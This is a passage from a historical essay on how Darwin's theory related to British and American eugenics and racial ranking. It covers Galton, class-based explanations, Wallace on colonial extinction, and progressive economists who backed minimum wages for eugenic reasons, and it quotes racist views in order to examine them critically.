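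Other passages suggest a deeper change. Moralists of many creeds had taught that people are too weak to do what they know is right. In 1865 Galton attributed this weakness to human instincts, which natural selection had formed among savages and which had not yet caught up with civilisation. He took the sense of original sin as a sign that man was "rapidly rising" from a low state, whereas Christians thought he had fallen from a high one. In *Inquiries into Human Faculty* (1883), he similarly wrote that people partly inherit their conscience, and that it fails them where it reflects the habits of earlier generations who lived differently.

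Darwin had also explained sympathy as a product of evolution, but he still called it noble and obeyed it. Galton's account allowed him to overrule a scruple by classing it as a leftover from an earlier way of life, though he had no way to tell from it which scruples were leftovers. This is good evidence that evolution affected Galton's moral thinking, since it is difficult to name a class or profession that stood to gain from a new theory of original sin.

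Galton's idea of the person had also changed. In the 1865 essay he denied that heaven makes a new element for every infant, and described mankind as "one continuous system" that keeps pushing out branches. He later compared each individual to a wave, which never wholly separates from the ocean. An injury to the stock can seem as real as an injury to a neighbour if people are seen as temporary forms of a lasting stock. *Eugenics as a Factor in Religion* based the creed on "the idea of evolution" and promised a far-sighted philanthropy and "a higher conception of patriotism". These were old values, but Galton now applied them largely to people not yet born.

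His remarks on charity come close to the test case of the hungry widow. Galton wrote in the memoir that charity attends to the individual and statesmanship to the nation, while eugenics cares for both. He believed that British charity was indirectly helping "the Unfit" to have children, and wanted donors to stop funding such "harmful forms". He could have let the widow keep her relief, but he wanted the redirected money to go to young couples who seemed likely to have the best children, and who on the whole would have needed it least. This suggests that he had changed his mind about more than how to relieve distress.

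In May 1904 Galton told the newly founded Sociological Society in London that eugenics must enter the national conscience "like a new religion". *Eugenics* (Galton, 1904), the paper he read there, argued that people could do quickly and kindly what nature does slowly and ruthlessly, and that because they had this power they also had a duty to use it. But being able to do something does not make it a duty, so Galton had to show that improving the stock was good. He asked his audience to imagine a wise sparrow collecting the moral opinions of the animals in a zoo at night. The animals would never agree on morals, since some of them ate the others, but all would rather be healthy than sick and good specimens of their kind than bad ones. He therefore proposed to leave morals out of eugenics as far as possible.

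Later in the same paper, however, Galton wanted the "useful classes" to have more than their share of the children, and looked forward to a nation better able to "fulfil our vast imperial opportunities". The sparrow in his fable could not have learned these aims from the other animals. Galton's definition of a good specimen did not specify any qualities until he supplied them, and he took them from the opinions of prosperous Londoners.

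Karl Pearson, the statistician who chaired that meeting, thought that Galton's purpose had been moral from the start. In his *Life of Francis Galton*, he wrote that the biologist Thomas Huxley attacked orthodox religion for holding back science, whereas Galton attacked it for holding back a higher morality. Pearson was Galton's disciple and held the chair of eugenics that Galton had endowed in his will, so he had reasons to portray Galton as a prophet. But Galton's writings mostly support Pearson's account.

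Darwin's theory seems to have changed what Galton was concerned about more than the standards he applied to it. He still admired energy, ability and success in examinations, and disliked cruelty and waste. But he seems to have acquired a sense of duty to a line of descent, which could outweigh his duty to its weaker members. Without Darwin, he would probably still have counted the relatives of eminent men, given what he had noticed at Cambridge, but he could hardly have called furthering evolution a religious duty.

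Bannister concedes that eugenics was a logical deduction from the *Origin*, and Paul cites him to show the near-consensus among historians that the two had some important link. But the deduction needs more premises than the book contains. Darwin had not argued in it that talent and character are hereditary, or that civilised life had checked selection among human beings. Nor does anything in the *Origin* imply that improving the stock justifies interfering with people's marriages, which Bannister partly admits when he makes the deduction depend on stifling one's moral scruples.

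Galton could have drawn some of his argument from stockbreeding without Darwin. The first part of his essay starts from breeders' power over animals and never mentions natural selection, which appears only in the second part. Darwin placed human beings among the animals, which made the breeders' argument apply to them, and added the fear of degeneration.

### The professional middle class

The Eugenics Education Society began in the winter of 1907–8. *Review of Eugenics and Politics in Britain 1900-1914* (1977) describes its mood at the time as "exuberant optimism" and quotes the medical journalist Caleb Saleeby's belief that eugenics was "going to save the world". By 1914 the society had roughly a thousand members. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who explained the movement by professional interests, asked what sort of people they were.

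His 1976 argument starts from how professionals earned their position. Landowners had estates and manufacturers had capital, but doctors and lecturers had only their education and qualifications. Eugenicists judged a person's worth to society by mental ability, which they believed nature had distributed unequally. They also wanted experts to manage the population. Professionals therefore ranked near the top and could expect to be those experts.

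MacKenzie relied heavily for evidence about the members on Lyndsay Farrall's 1969 doctoral thesis, *The Origins and Growth of the English Eugenics Movement*, which compared the society with the Galton Laboratory at University College London. MacKenzie's *Eugenics in Britain* lists people by name and occupation, using occupations he took mostly from *Who's Who* for 1914. The last eight in alphabetical order are three professors (of ethnology, of mind and logic, and of natural history), a physicist who was senior tutor of a Cambridge college, two physicians, a lecturer in midwifery and a newspaper columnist. None of the eight is listed as a manufacturer, landowner or trade unionist.

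Professors are well represented in *Who's Who*, so a list like this probably exaggerates their share of the ordinary membership. Even a perfect list would not prove that eugenics expressed the interests of the professional class. If eight in ten eugenists were professionals, and so were eight in ten members of a folklore society, the figures would only show who joined societies in Edwardian England. Most professionals also never joined. Britain had more than twenty thousand doctors, and a society with a thousand members in all can have recruited very few of them. The historian Geoffrey Searle objected on these grounds that eugenics won over only part of the class whose interests it was supposed to express.

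Galton met some of the resistance in person in 1904, in the discussion after his paper. The psychiatrist Henry Maudsley pointed out that Shakespeare's brothers had not distinguished themselves, and suspected that blind natural impulses might lead to better marriages than any rules would. A second doctor, Charles Mercier, said that heredity worked in practice much like chance. Galton had praised the Chinese custom of honouring parents for their children's achievements, and Mercier asked whether parents should also hang when their children committed murder. Both men were successful professionals who had as much to gain as Pearson from a doctrine of inherited ability.

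MacKenzie's thesis is compatible with this if it means only that the doctrine suited the professional class and that most of its supporters came from that class. But a shared class cannot explain why Pearson accepted the doctrine and Maudsley doubted it. One possible explanation is that they judged the evidence differently.

In 1979 the political theorist Michael Freeden pointed to real affinities between eugenics and progressive thought. He was arguing against a view many people have held, cruder than MacKenzie's, that eugenics was conservatism presented as science. Liberals and socialists who wanted the state to plan for the community's welfare could easily extend the plan to births. Pearson called himself a socialist, and Sidney Webb, a leader of the socialist Fabian Society, told eugenists in 1910 that they could not consistently believe in laissez-faire and must "interfere, interfere,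 interfere!"

Renwick (2016), in *Population and Social Mobility*, credits MacKenzie with drawing attention to the wide range of political commitments among British eugenists and to the class assumptions underlying them. Paul describes the movement's supporters in all parties as middle-class. The left and right of the movement disagreed about property, but a Fabian civil servant and a Conservative doctor did similar work and had passed similar examinations. MacKenzie would have predicted that they would agree about eugenics.

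The evidence from opponents of eugenics is more mixed. According to Paul, the British Labour Party opposed sterilization because it thought its own members were potential targets, which fits an explanation based on interests very well. The Catholic Church opposed sterilization along with contraception and abortion, on grounds that applied to Catholics of every class, including doctors. Josiah Wedgwood, a Liberal member of Parliament from the family of Darwin's mother and wife, fought the Mental Deficiency Bill of 1912 and 1913 to defend personal liberty, because it let the authorities detain people whom doctors had classed as defective. Neither he nor the Catholic doctors had a class interest in opposing these measures.

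Labour was also divided. In 1931, the Labour MP Archibald Church asked the House of Commons for leave to introduce a bill for voluntary sterilization. The House refused by 167 votes to 89, and Britain never passed a sterilization law like those in some American states.

### Fisher and the cost of children

Between the wars, Ronald Fisher, a statistician and a founder of population genetics, campaigned for family allowances proportional to parents' earnings, so that a professor would receive more for each child than a labourer. This proposal closely fits MacKenzie's argument.

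Fisher's argument for family allowances proportional to income, in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), began from the expense of raising children. A couple with one child can spend more on schooling that child than a couple with six can spend on each of theirs, so people from small families tend to rise in society. Able people also tend to rise. Over the generations, Fisher reasoned, hereditary ability and a hereditary tendency to have few children would collect in the same families at the top, and the ability would die out with those families. A flat allowance would barely affect a barrister's decision to have another child, because it would cover so little of what barristers spent on their children. A proportional allowance would reduce the financial penalty for parents at every level of income.

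Fisher's policy follows from his theory, but it would also have paid people like Fisher. He and his wife had a very large family on a modest salary, which suggests that he believed what he said, since he could have flattered his class without having so many children. Once he had them, though, he stood to gain from the allowances. How much his class would have gained depended on who paid for them. If childless professionals had paid, the money would have moved within the class, and many of its members would have lost. Parliament introduced family allowances in 1945 at a flat five shillings a week for each child after the first, which by Fisher's reasoning gave the most encouragement to the parents who least needed it.

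### One policy from opposite theories of heredity

Most Lamarckians had a reason to prefer social reform to selective breeding, but the British zoologist Ernest William MacBride wanted to restrict the breeding of people he considered unfit, and he thought some races were permanently inferior. He was one of the last prominent defenders of Lamarckism, and in the midwife toad affair he sided with the Viennese biologist Paul Kammerer, who said he had made toads inherit an acquired trait.

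MacBride reconciled these opinions by adding two assumptions. He assumed that progress through the inheritance of acquired traits is very slow, so no reform could raise a backward population within a period that mattered to politicians. He also assumed that bad surroundings damage the hereditary material, so slum families would pass on the effects of the slum. The inheritance of acquired traits had made other people hopeful about the poor, but with these assumptions it gave MacBride a reason to stop the poor from having children.

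The historian Peter Bowler, who studied MacBride's case in 1984, concluded that scientific theories have no intrinsic links with social views. He warned scholars who insist that scientific knowledge is social that the same theory may acquire different political meanings in different settings. MacKenzie agreed about the theories but replied that no consistent sociologist of knowledge had ever said that a theory has inherent politics. He argued that the links depend on particular social circumstances, and that people can always break or revise them and often do. He had made the same point in his 1976 article, using Wallace as the example, and again in a footnote to a later book.

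Examples of every combination are easy to find.

| | Wanted to restrict the breeding of the "unfit" | Opposed such restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Thought acquired traits were not inherited, or hardly | Galton | Wallace |
| Thought acquired traits were inherited | MacBride | Kropotkin |

The exchange therefore settles a point of logic on which the two men already agreed. A belief about heredity does not commit anyone to a policy on breeding, so a historian cannot infer a biologist's politics from his biology. The exchange does not settle whether one belief made one policy more likely. Four examples cannot show how many people shared each person's views, and if most opponents of Lamarck favoured eugenics while most of his followers did not, the theory could still have influenced opinion a good deal. Nor did Bowler and MacKenzie settle whether professional interests created the links that existed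 in Britain. MacBride is not evidence against MacKenzie's thesis, because he was a professor and supported the policy that the thesis would lead one to expect of him.

MacBride seems to have reached his conclusion before his premises. He held a theory that normally supported reform, and chose additional assumptions that made it an argument against reform. But he may have believed those assumptions independently of that conclusion. The assumption that acquired characteristics are inherited slowly was a reasonable guess for a Lamarckian who had seen so many experiments fail to show any such inheritance.

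In 1917 the geneticist Reginald Punnett pointed out that the eugenists' favoured policy of preventing feeble-minded people from having children would work slowly if the condition came from a recessive gene. Such a gene shows itself only in people with two copies, and most copies would be in healthy carriers. Even if nobody with the condition ever had children, it would take about 22 generations to reduce it from one person in a hundred to one in a thousand. Most eugenists who knew genetics still supported the policy. Fisher replied in 1924 that it would reduce the condition by about 17 per cent in the first generation alone, which he thought well worthwhile. By the 1930s British campaigners for voluntary sterilization were also arguing that mentally defective people made bad parents, whether or not their condition was inherited.

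## Racial hierarchy before and after Darwin

Galton published his first essay on breeding six years after the *Origin*, so there is no earlier British eugenics to compare with what came later. Race allows something closer to a before-and-after comparison. By 1859, scientists in Europe and America had been ranking peoples for decades, usually with Europeans at the top and Africans or Australians at the bottom. Many explained the differences by saying that the races had separate origins. Darwin's theory implied that they were wrong about the origins. If the theory drove racial opinion, either the ranking or the recommended treatment of different races should have changed with it.

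### Races with separate origins

Monogenists believed that all human beings were one species with a common ancestry, which most of them traced to Adam and Eve. Polygenists believed that the races had separate origins and were different species. Many polygenists supposed that God had created each race in its own region, but some wanted an explanation without miracles. One was the anatomist Robert Knox, who wrote that "race, or hereditary descent, is everything" (quoted in Bowler 2009, *Evolution, Society, and Culture, 1875-1925*).

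The Philadelphia physician Samuel Morton supplied measurements to support polygenism. In *Crania Americana* (1839) and later books, he compared the capacity of skulls from different peoples and concluded that Europeans had the largest brains. According to Kenny's *From the Curse of Ham to the Curse of Nature* (2007), this conclusion soon became commonplace, but it did not impress Thomas Hodgkin, a Quaker doctor who had studied in Edinburgh with both Morton and Knox. Hodgkin had examined skulls himself and found more variety among individuals in one locality than between distant peoples. Kenny also repeats Stephen Jay Gould's charge that Morton fudged his figures. Anthropologists who remeasured many of the skulls in 2011 found Morton's figures mostly accurate, which makes the charge doubtful but does not affect Hodgkin's objection.

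Defenders of slavery in the United States could use either polygenism or the biblical account of human origins. Understanding Race, a website of the American Anthropological Association, reports that Morton used his influence to argue for black inferiority when John Calhoun, the Secretary of State, was trying to annex Texas as a slave state. In 1854 the Alabama surgeon Josiah Nott and the Egyptologist George Gliddon popularised polygenism in *Types of Mankind*. But the theory contradicted Genesis, and many Southern slaveholders preferred the biblical argument that Noah had condemned the descendants of his son Ham to be servants.

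Arthur de Gobineau, a French aristocrat and diplomat, also argued for racial hierarchy without relying on separate creation. His *Essay on the Inequality of the Human Races* (1853–1855) formally accepted the biblical story of a single origin but treated the differences between races as permanent. He held that white conquerors had founded every great civilisation and that each one decayed as they mixed with the peoples they ruled. He expected the mixing to continue until mankind sank into mediocrity. His theory was as harsh as most later ones, but it did not include natural selection or progress. In 1856 Nott and Henry Hotze, later a propagandist for the Confederacy, produced an American translation. Both men wanted slavery to continue, and Understanding Race says their translation contained significant omissions and distortions.

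### What common descent changed

Some of the polygenists' best evidence came from Egypt. Paintings and sculptures four or five thousand years old showed African and Semitic faces much like modern ones. If the races had not changed since then, it was hard to see when they could have diverged from a single family only a few thousand years old. Archaeologists weakened this argument around 1860 by showing that humans had existed for far longer than the Bible implied.

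In *The Origin of Human Races and the Antiquity of Man* (1864), Wallace tried to settle the dispute with natural selection. He conceded that the polygenists had the better case on the evidence each side had produced. He then argued that selection acts strongly on animals because each must look after itself, so a grazing animal that is slightly ill falls to the first predator. Human beings feed their sick, divide their work, and make clothes and spears where an animal would have to grow fur or claws. Once they began doing so, selection largely stopped changing their bodies and worked on their minds and morals instead. Wallace concluded that the bodily differences between races must be older than human intelligence and date from a time when a single race without speech or sympathy was spreading across the world. On this account, there had been one original race of man if members of that early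 race counted as human, and many if they did not.

Common descent alone gave no one a reason to rank the living races. Bowler contrasts two family trees. On a Darwinian tree, the races are branches that diverged from a common ancestor, and none is an earlier stage of another. On the tree many Victorian evolutionists preferred, a main trunk leads up to Europeans, and the "lower" races are side branches that stopped developing soon after they left it. This second tree owed more to Lamarck, and to the idea that an embryo repeats the history of its species, than to natural selection.

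The zoologist Ernst Haeckel, Darwin's best-known advocate in Germany, ranked the human races in a popular book of 1868, treating them as separate species and placing those he called woolly-haired nearest to the apes. Nobody had yet found a fossil of an ape-like human ancestor, but Haeckel wrote that it required "but a slight stretch of the imagination" to picture one because, he claimed, the lowest of these peoples closely resembled the highest apes. Marks (2012), who quotes the passage in *Evolutionary ideologies*, argues that early Darwinians sacrificed the full humanity of non-Europeans to win arguments against biblical traditionalists. The image of Africans as halfway between Europeans and apes was older than Darwin's theory, but it now filled a gap in the evidence for evolution. Haeckel therefore had a motive for keeping the ranking that had nothing to do with owning slaves or colonies.

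Some evolutionists also continued to believe that human races had separate origins. Carl Vogt, a zoologist in Geneva, argued that white people descended from the chimpanzee, black people from the gorilla and East Asians from the orangutan. Bowler calls this a minority view, though a few writers still held it in the early twentieth century.

| Writer | Origin of the races | One species? | Europeans ranked highest? |
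|---|---|---|---|
| Morton, Nott and Gliddon | Separate from the start | No | Yes |
| Vogt | Different apes | No | Yes |
| Haeckel | Long separate development | No | Yes |
| Wallace, 1864 | One race without speech | Depends on when "man" begins | Yes |
| Darwin, 1871 | A fairly recent common ancestor | Yes | Yes |

If these men were rationalizing, we would expect the pattern in the last column, where they replaced the failed reason for the ranking with another and hardly changed the order. But a ranking is partly a belief about facts, and a person could have held it honestly on evidence unrelated to origins, such as Morton's skulls or the lack of metal tools. The anthropologist Edward Tylor arranged living cultures on a single ladder without using natural selection. Someone who thought as he did could have accepted common descent, kept the ranking, and updated only their means by revising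 the policies that depended on separate creation.

An unchanged racial ranking is also compatible with value reinterpretation, because the meaning of "lower" could change. Morton thought a lower race had a permanent place in nature, while Haeckel saw it as a stage that the rest of mankind had left behind. People may feel they owe less to a race they see as a remnant of the past than to one they see as permanent. The ranking alone is therefore not enough to decide between the three explanations. Better evidence would come from people who had rejected the ranking before Darwin, or from what people thought should happen to those at the bottom.

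Kenny argues that Darwinians such as Thomas Huxley changed the outlook of the Ethnological Society of London in the 1860s. The society began with a meeting at Hodgkin's home in 1843, and its early monogenists, who believed that all human beings were one species, treated the races as equal in practice. In the 1860s the society kept that belief but came to accept that the races were irrevocably unequal. In politics, this position differed little from polygenism, the view that the races had separate origins. Kenny adds that the new view supported churchmen who were retreating from the ideal of the "Native Church", in which converts would run their own churches under their own clergy.

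This is some of the strongest evidence that Darwinism made racial opinion harsher, because Hodgkin's circle had no slaves or plantations to defend. However, a society's outlook can change when new members join, even if none of the old members change their minds. British opinion was also hardening for other reasons, including the rebellions in India in 1857 and Jamaica in 1865.

### The London dispute

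James Hunt, a speech therapist, broke away from the Ethnological Society in 1863 and became president of a rival, the Anthropological Society of London. That year he read its members a paper, *On the negro's place in nature*, in which he defended the subjection and even the slavery of black people and argued that there were several human species. Hunt sent Huxley a copy inscribed "with the best respect of the author".

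Hunt's rejection of Darwin's theory suggests that it was more than a convenient cover for racial hierarchy. Wallace presented the theory to Hunt's Anthropological Society in an 1864 paper, before an audience of hundreds, but Hunt was unimpressed. According to Theories of Race's *James Hunt*, an online biography, he regarded "Darwinism" as monogenism in disguise, and his society remained hostile to it after his death.

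Hunt set out his reasons in *On the Application of the Principle of Natural Selection to Anthropology*, a paper he gave in August 1866 at the British Association for the Advancement of Science meeting in Nottingham. He complained that Huxley and Wallace wanted people to accept a single origin on faith, with no more evidence than the theologians had. Huxley had admitted that neither history nor archaeology showed the races to have been any different in the past. Huxley had also written that nobody could now claim that two human stocks differed as much as a chimpanzee and an orangutan, but Hunt quoted the Harvard naturalist Louis Agassiz, who did claim this. Hunt thought Wallace had in effect conceded the argument, because the common ancestor Wallace proposed had no speech or moral feeling and so, for Hunt, could not be called human. Hunt concluded that Wallace really believed in many original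 races.

Hunt's resistance shows that Darwin's theory was not equally useful to everyone. He saw that common descent threatened the separation of races he cared about, and anti-slavery families like Darwin's welcomed the idea for that very reason.

Hunt nevertheless said that he accepted "the great principle of natural development", and he expected many objections to Darwin's theory to disappear once somebody separated it from the idea that mankind is a single species. He recommended Vogt, who traced the human races to three kinds of ape, as a logical Darwinian. Kenny thinks that historians have exaggerated the polygenists' hostility to evolution, since many of them saw in it a way to explain how several human species arose. Hunt was willing to accept the theory so long as it kept his human species separate. This looks a good deal like rationalization, in which the conclusion is fixed and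 the theory is adjusted to fit it.

Hunt also did not need a new justification for racial hierarchy in 1866, because polygenism was still respectable enough to provide one. American manufacturers could similarly use Malthus and the Bible to justify their own interests. Hunt's dislike of Darwin's version is therefore weak evidence about the motives of later writers, who could no longer rely on separate creation.

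The dispute also shows that the racial ranking was only loosely tied to policy, since Huxley and Hunt agreed that white people were superior but disagreed about slavery. Huxley welcomed the end of American slavery in 1865 while insisting that black people were not, on average, the equals of white people. Despite this disagreement, Hunt defended Huxley in the Nottingham paper against a writer named George Moore, who had accused Huxley of beginning his research out of prejudice against Christianity. Hunt said that to impute motives for scientific opinions was "not only unscientific, but most ungenerous".

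### Extinction as progress

Wallace's 1864 paper also predicted what would happen to the peoples at the bottom of the ranking, and here Darwin's theory seems to have added something. Wallace told the Anthropological Society that the preservation of favoured races led to "the inevitable extinction of all those low and mentally undeveloped populations" that Europeans met. He said that Native Americans, Tasmanians, Australians and New Zealanders were dying "not from any one special cause" but from an unequal struggle, just as European weeds were overrunning the plants of America and Australia. He argued that the higher races "must displace" the lower, and that eventually a single race would fill the world, so sympathetic and self-controlled that it would need no government.

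Bowler says Wallace accepted that every race had reached the same mental level. That may describe Wallace's later views, but in this paper he calls the Australians the lowest of modern races.

It is hard to find an interest that explains Wallace's argument, since he had no fortune and no colonial estate. In a footnote he credited Spencer's *Social Statics* with suggesting the paper, and his utopia, in which nobody infringes the equal freedom of others, rests on Spencer's central principle. Spencer, however, detested colonial conquest. Wallace still valued freedom and sympathy for all mankind, but by "all mankind" he now meant the descendants of the peoples who won the struggle for existence, which comes close to value reinterpretation.

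It is less clear how much of this he owed to natural selection, because the comparison between dying peoples and dying species was older than the theory. In the 1845 edition of his travel journal, Darwin wrote that "[w]herever the European has trod, death seems to pursue the aboriginal". Paul quotes this and his next remark, that human varieties act on each other like animal species, "the stronger always extirpating the weaker". Darwin had already worked out natural selection in private by then, so the passage might look like an early application of it.

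However, the sentence about death pursuing the aboriginal is already in the first edition of Darwin's journal, published in 1839 as a volume of the *Narrative of the surveying voyages of his majesty's ships Adventure and Beagle*. De Beer and Rowlands (1969, *Historical Series*) date the notebooks in which Darwin developed his theory from July 1837 to July 1839. He wrote most of the journal in 1837, a year before he read Malthus and arrived at natural selection. Lyell, whose geology Darwin had studied on the voyage, had already compared the extinction of species with colonists' destruction of native peoples and predicted that Aboriginal Australians and North American Indians would disappear within a few centuries.

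In the 1839 volume Darwin mentioned several evident causes of the deaths and supposed that "some more mysterious agency" was also at work. Wallace proposed a law in place of this mysterious agency. He also considered the deaths useful, because he thought the human mind improves as peoples with better minds replace others. Darwin adopted this argument in the *Descent*, where he expected the standard of morality to rise as civilised nations supplanted "barbarous" ones. Paul writes that the colonists' methods repelled Darwin but that he was sure the results would be beneficial.

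Such a law makes it easier to excuse people. In 1837 a parliamentary committee on the native peoples of British settlements had blamed much of the same destruction on settlers, who took land, sold liquor and killed native people. The committee wanted the government to restrain them. A reader who accepted Wallace's account could deplore the killings and still believe that restraining the settlers would make no difference in the end.

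By 1900 some scientists openly approved of white settlers replacing native peoples. Pearson wrote that people were wrong to regret it when a "capable and stalwart race of white men" took the place of dark-skinned people who could not make full use of their land or add to human knowledge. He said he did not want "a brutalising destruction of human life", but he took satisfaction in what had happened in America and Australia. In 1911 the Oxford geologist William Sollas argued that a people's claim to land rests on its power to use it, not on having been there first. Colonists had long used John Locke's version of this argument against Native Americans. Sollas added a warning that natural selection would punish any race that failed in what he saw as its duty to increase its own strength.

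The anatomist Arthur Keith applied the same thinking to prehistory. In 1915 he wrote that anyone who had watched the fate of the native peoples of America and Australia would have no difficulty explaining what became of the Neanderthals: "A more virile form extinguished him." Bowler regards the idea of racial competition as a genuine form of social Darwinism, because Darwin believed that varieties and species compete for territory. Bowler adds that many who promoted this idea thought Lamarckian or other forces had formed the races.

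Crook found few serious Darwinian theories of empire, and those he found had few readers. This is good evidence that Darwinism did not drive British expansion, which in any case began centuries before the *Origin*. But Crook was looking for arguments that Britain should rule other peoples, whereas Wallace and Keith were writing about human origins and mentioned the colonies as illustrations. Passages like theirs would not count as theories of empire, but they could have affected how readers felt about the people who were dying.

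Bannister usually finds that writers shrank from celebrating human struggle in Darwinian terms, but he allows that race is "perhaps one exception". Responding to an earlier survey by Bowler, he accepts that some Europeans thought it desirable for struggle to eliminate "inferior" races. He objects that Bowler has not shown that they literally called for extinction, or that there were many of them. He has a case on the first point, since Pearson disowned the killing and Sollas told races to strengthen themselves. But requiring a literal call for extinction sets the standard too high for a question about values. Somebody who believes that a people's disappearance will improve mankind has less reason to try to prevent it, even if they never call for it.

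Bannister explains the exception by saying that Christian and Enlightenment scruples kept people from applying Darwin's ideas to society but generally broke down where non-whites were concerned. His explanation is supported by the fact that the racial ranking predates Darwin. If Europeans already had fewer scruples about Africans and Aboriginal Australians than about their own poor, Darwin's theory met less resistance on race and had less to change. Bannister also notes that American writers who predicted a racial bloodbath usually asked the government to prevent it through segregation or some other measure, which they would hardly have done if they had wanted natural selection to take its course.

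## American progressives and eugenics

American progressives typically wanted the government to prevent racial conflict, which natural selection could supposedly have settled. Between about 1890 and 1920, these reformers won an income tax, food inspection, limits on working hours and the first state minimum wages. They thought laissez-faire had failed, but many of them were as fond of biology as the defenders of laissez-faire were. Leonard calls Lester Ward, Edward Ross and John Commons "enthusiastic biologizers". Hofstadter recorded this side of the reformers, but his readers mostly forgot it. Its existence suggests that Darwinism was more than an excuse for the rich, since the progressives wanted to tax and regulate the rich. But the progressives had interests of their own, as professors, as native-born whites and as would-be protectors of American workers.

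### What the economists wrote

Among American progressives, economists left the clearest record of eugenic views. *Eugenics and Economics in the Progressive Era* (Leonard 2005) quotes dozens of them from their books and speeches. Francis Walker, Simon Patten, Henry Farnam, Frank Fetter and Henry Seager all served as president of the American Economic Association between 1886 and 1922, and all worried in print that people they considered unfit were multiplying.

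Several also worked through the American Association for Labor Legislation, which professors founded in 1905 to press for safer workplaces, shorter hours and minimum wages. *The Progressive Legacy Rolls On* (Magness, 2018) quotes its first president, Richard Ely, on a "human rubbish-heap" of feeble people whom society should discourage from having children. Commons, its second president, complained that competition for jobs "has no respect for the superior races" and lets the race that needs least displace the others. Ross popularised the term "race suicide" to describe a superior people having fewer and fewer children because it will not compete with an inferior one.

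Walker used population statistics to support his claim of race suicide. Early forecasts of the American population in 1840 and 1850 had assumed little immigration. The forecasts proved accurate even though immigration was large, so Walker concluded that immigration had caused native-born Americans to have fewer children. His critics replied that native fertility had started falling before immigration rose, and that city life, later marriage and higher living standards explained the fall. Leonard reports that other economists ignored these critics.

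Quotations like these show that eugenics was respectable among leading economists, but not how many of their colleagues disagreed or how far eugenics determined the laws these economists wanted. Examining a policy they defended in detail helps answer those questions.

### Why losing jobs could count as a benefit

Several progressives saw job losses as a reason to adopt a minimum wage, whereas most economists today would see them as a reason against it.

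1. If the law sets a wage higher than some workers' labour is worth, employers will dismiss those workers.
2. The dismissed workers are "unemployable", meaning that they cannot earn a decent living by their own efforts.
3. They cannot do so because of bad heredity or inferior race.
4. Once they are out of the labour market, they no longer drag down the wages of better workers, and the state can identify them and stop them from having children.
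5. The job losses therefore benefit society.

Opponents of the minimum wage, such as the economists Alfred Marshall and John Bates Clark, agreed that it would put some people out of work, and considered this a harm. The British socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb, by contrast, wrote in 1897 that for some people unemployment was "not a mark of social disease, but actually of social health". Seager linked the minimum wage to eugenics in 1913. He wanted to give the low-paid special training first, and to class those who still could not support themselves as defectives. He then wanted the state to cut off what he considered undesirable lines of heredity "by isolation or sterilization".

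The third step is the weakest. A low wage may come from illness, poor schooling or a town with only one employer, and a worker's failure in a training course does not show that his children would fail it too. Seager's training would have removed some of these causes, but he had no test for heredity in the people who remained.

Other progressives gave a different reason for the third step. They said that immigrants accepted low wages because they were used to living on less, even if they worked well. Scott Nearing, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, imagined an employer who pays a Scotsman $3 a day until "an equally efficient Lithuanian" offers to do the work for $2. A legal minimum of $3 would stop the Lithuanian from undercutting the Scotsman, but it would not show that the Lithuanian was unemployable, since his work was worth as much as the Scotsman's. The employer would have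 to choose between two equally good workers, and might choose by prejudice.

One version of the argument excluded people as incompetent, while the other excluded them as competent workers who accepted low wages. Commons used both, calling African Americans indolent while warning that hard-working immigrants would displace races he considered better. When the reasons conflict but the people to be excluded stay the same, the wish to exclude them probably came first. This is stronger evidence against Commons than against Seager, who used only one version.

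Wage subsidies are a better test of what these reformers wanted, because the state could have relieved poverty by topping up low wages while letting everyone keep working. Royal Meeker, an economist who later became US Commissioner of Labor, considered such a plan in 1910 and rejected it, arguing that it was better for the state to "support the inefficient wholly and prevent the multiplication of the breed". He was not just protecting taxpayers, since he was ready to spend public money on the poor, perhaps more than a subsidy would have cost. Emily Greene Balch, an economist and future winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, similarly objected in 1907 to feeding schoolchildren without regard to who their parents were. Both put concern about heredity ahead of a kinder policy that was available.

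People could support eugenics without supporting a minimum wage, and vice versa. Frank Taussig of Harvard had little enthusiasm for minimum wages but wrote that society should prevent the feeble-minded, drunkards and tramps from "propagating their kind". John Ryan, a Catholic priest and the author of *A Living Wage*, campaigned for a legal minimum and later wrote a pamphlet against sterilization. His case for the minimum wage was that every worker had a claim to a decent living, and it did not depend on anyone losing a job.

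### Wages

One possible prior interest is the pay of native-born workers. To show that it came first, a historian would need to find demands for higher wages or fewer competitors that were made before anyone added biological arguments. There is some evidence of this. Leonard traces the idea that wages should meet a worker's needs to labour unions and reformers of the 1880s, who argued for it without eugenics. Ross, too, had attacked the use of Chinese labour on the railroads before Stanford University forced him out in 1900, and he published his theory of race suicide in 1901.

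Steinbaum and Weisberger (2017), in *The Intellectual Legacy of Progressive Economics*, a critical review of Leonard's later book *Illiberal Reformers*, defend a version of this explanation. They concede that the progressives held exclusionary views but say that they aimed to raise the bargaining power of a narrowly defined set of workers. Magness replies that they give no evidence for this motive, and that Ely, Commons and Ross ranked the races in passages that had little to do with bargaining. The second point is weaker than he thinks, because someone can despise other races and also want to exclude them to raise wages, but it does show that wages were not the only motive.

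Irving Fisher, a Yale economist and a founder of the American Eugenics Society, separated the economic and eugenic motives for restricting immigration. In 1921 he told the Eugenics Research Association that, if he could leave race and eugenics aside, he would lean towards thinking unrestricted immigration "economically advantageous to the country as a whole". He still wanted to restrict it. Native labourers might have lost even if the country gained, but Fisher did not base his case for restriction on their losses.

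Organised labour did not always want what the economists wanted for it, either. Leonard notes in *Mistaking Eugenics for Social Darwinism* that Samuel Gompers, head of the American Federation of Labor, came to prefer collective bargaining to laws on pay and hours. Gompers called the economists' group the American Association for the Assassination of Labor.

### The authority of experts

Professors stood to gain from a state that needed advice. If this interest came first, they should have sought a role in government before they took up biology, and preferred eugenic schemes run by experts. The second prediction fits the evidence well. Leonard argues that progressives came to eugenics through the same beliefs that led them to labour laws. They trusted statistics to reveal the causes of social problems, put society before the individual, and thought that disinterested experts should run public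 administration. Fisher wrote in 1907 that the world consisted of "the educated and the ignorant", and that progress required the first to dominate the second.

Farnam warned in 1888 that social improvements were multiplying the unfit, seventeen years before he helped found the labour-law association, so he did not adopt the worry to promote it. He was already an academic in 1888, however, and may have had the professional interest too.

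As with the class explanation of British eugenics, it is also hard to explain the particular doctrine by the general interest. An economist could become indispensable without supporting sterilization, by advising on railway rates or tariffs, which needed just as much expertise. A wish for authority explains why progressives liked plans that experts would manage, but not why they thought Italians or the feeble-minded were the problem.

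### Racial preference

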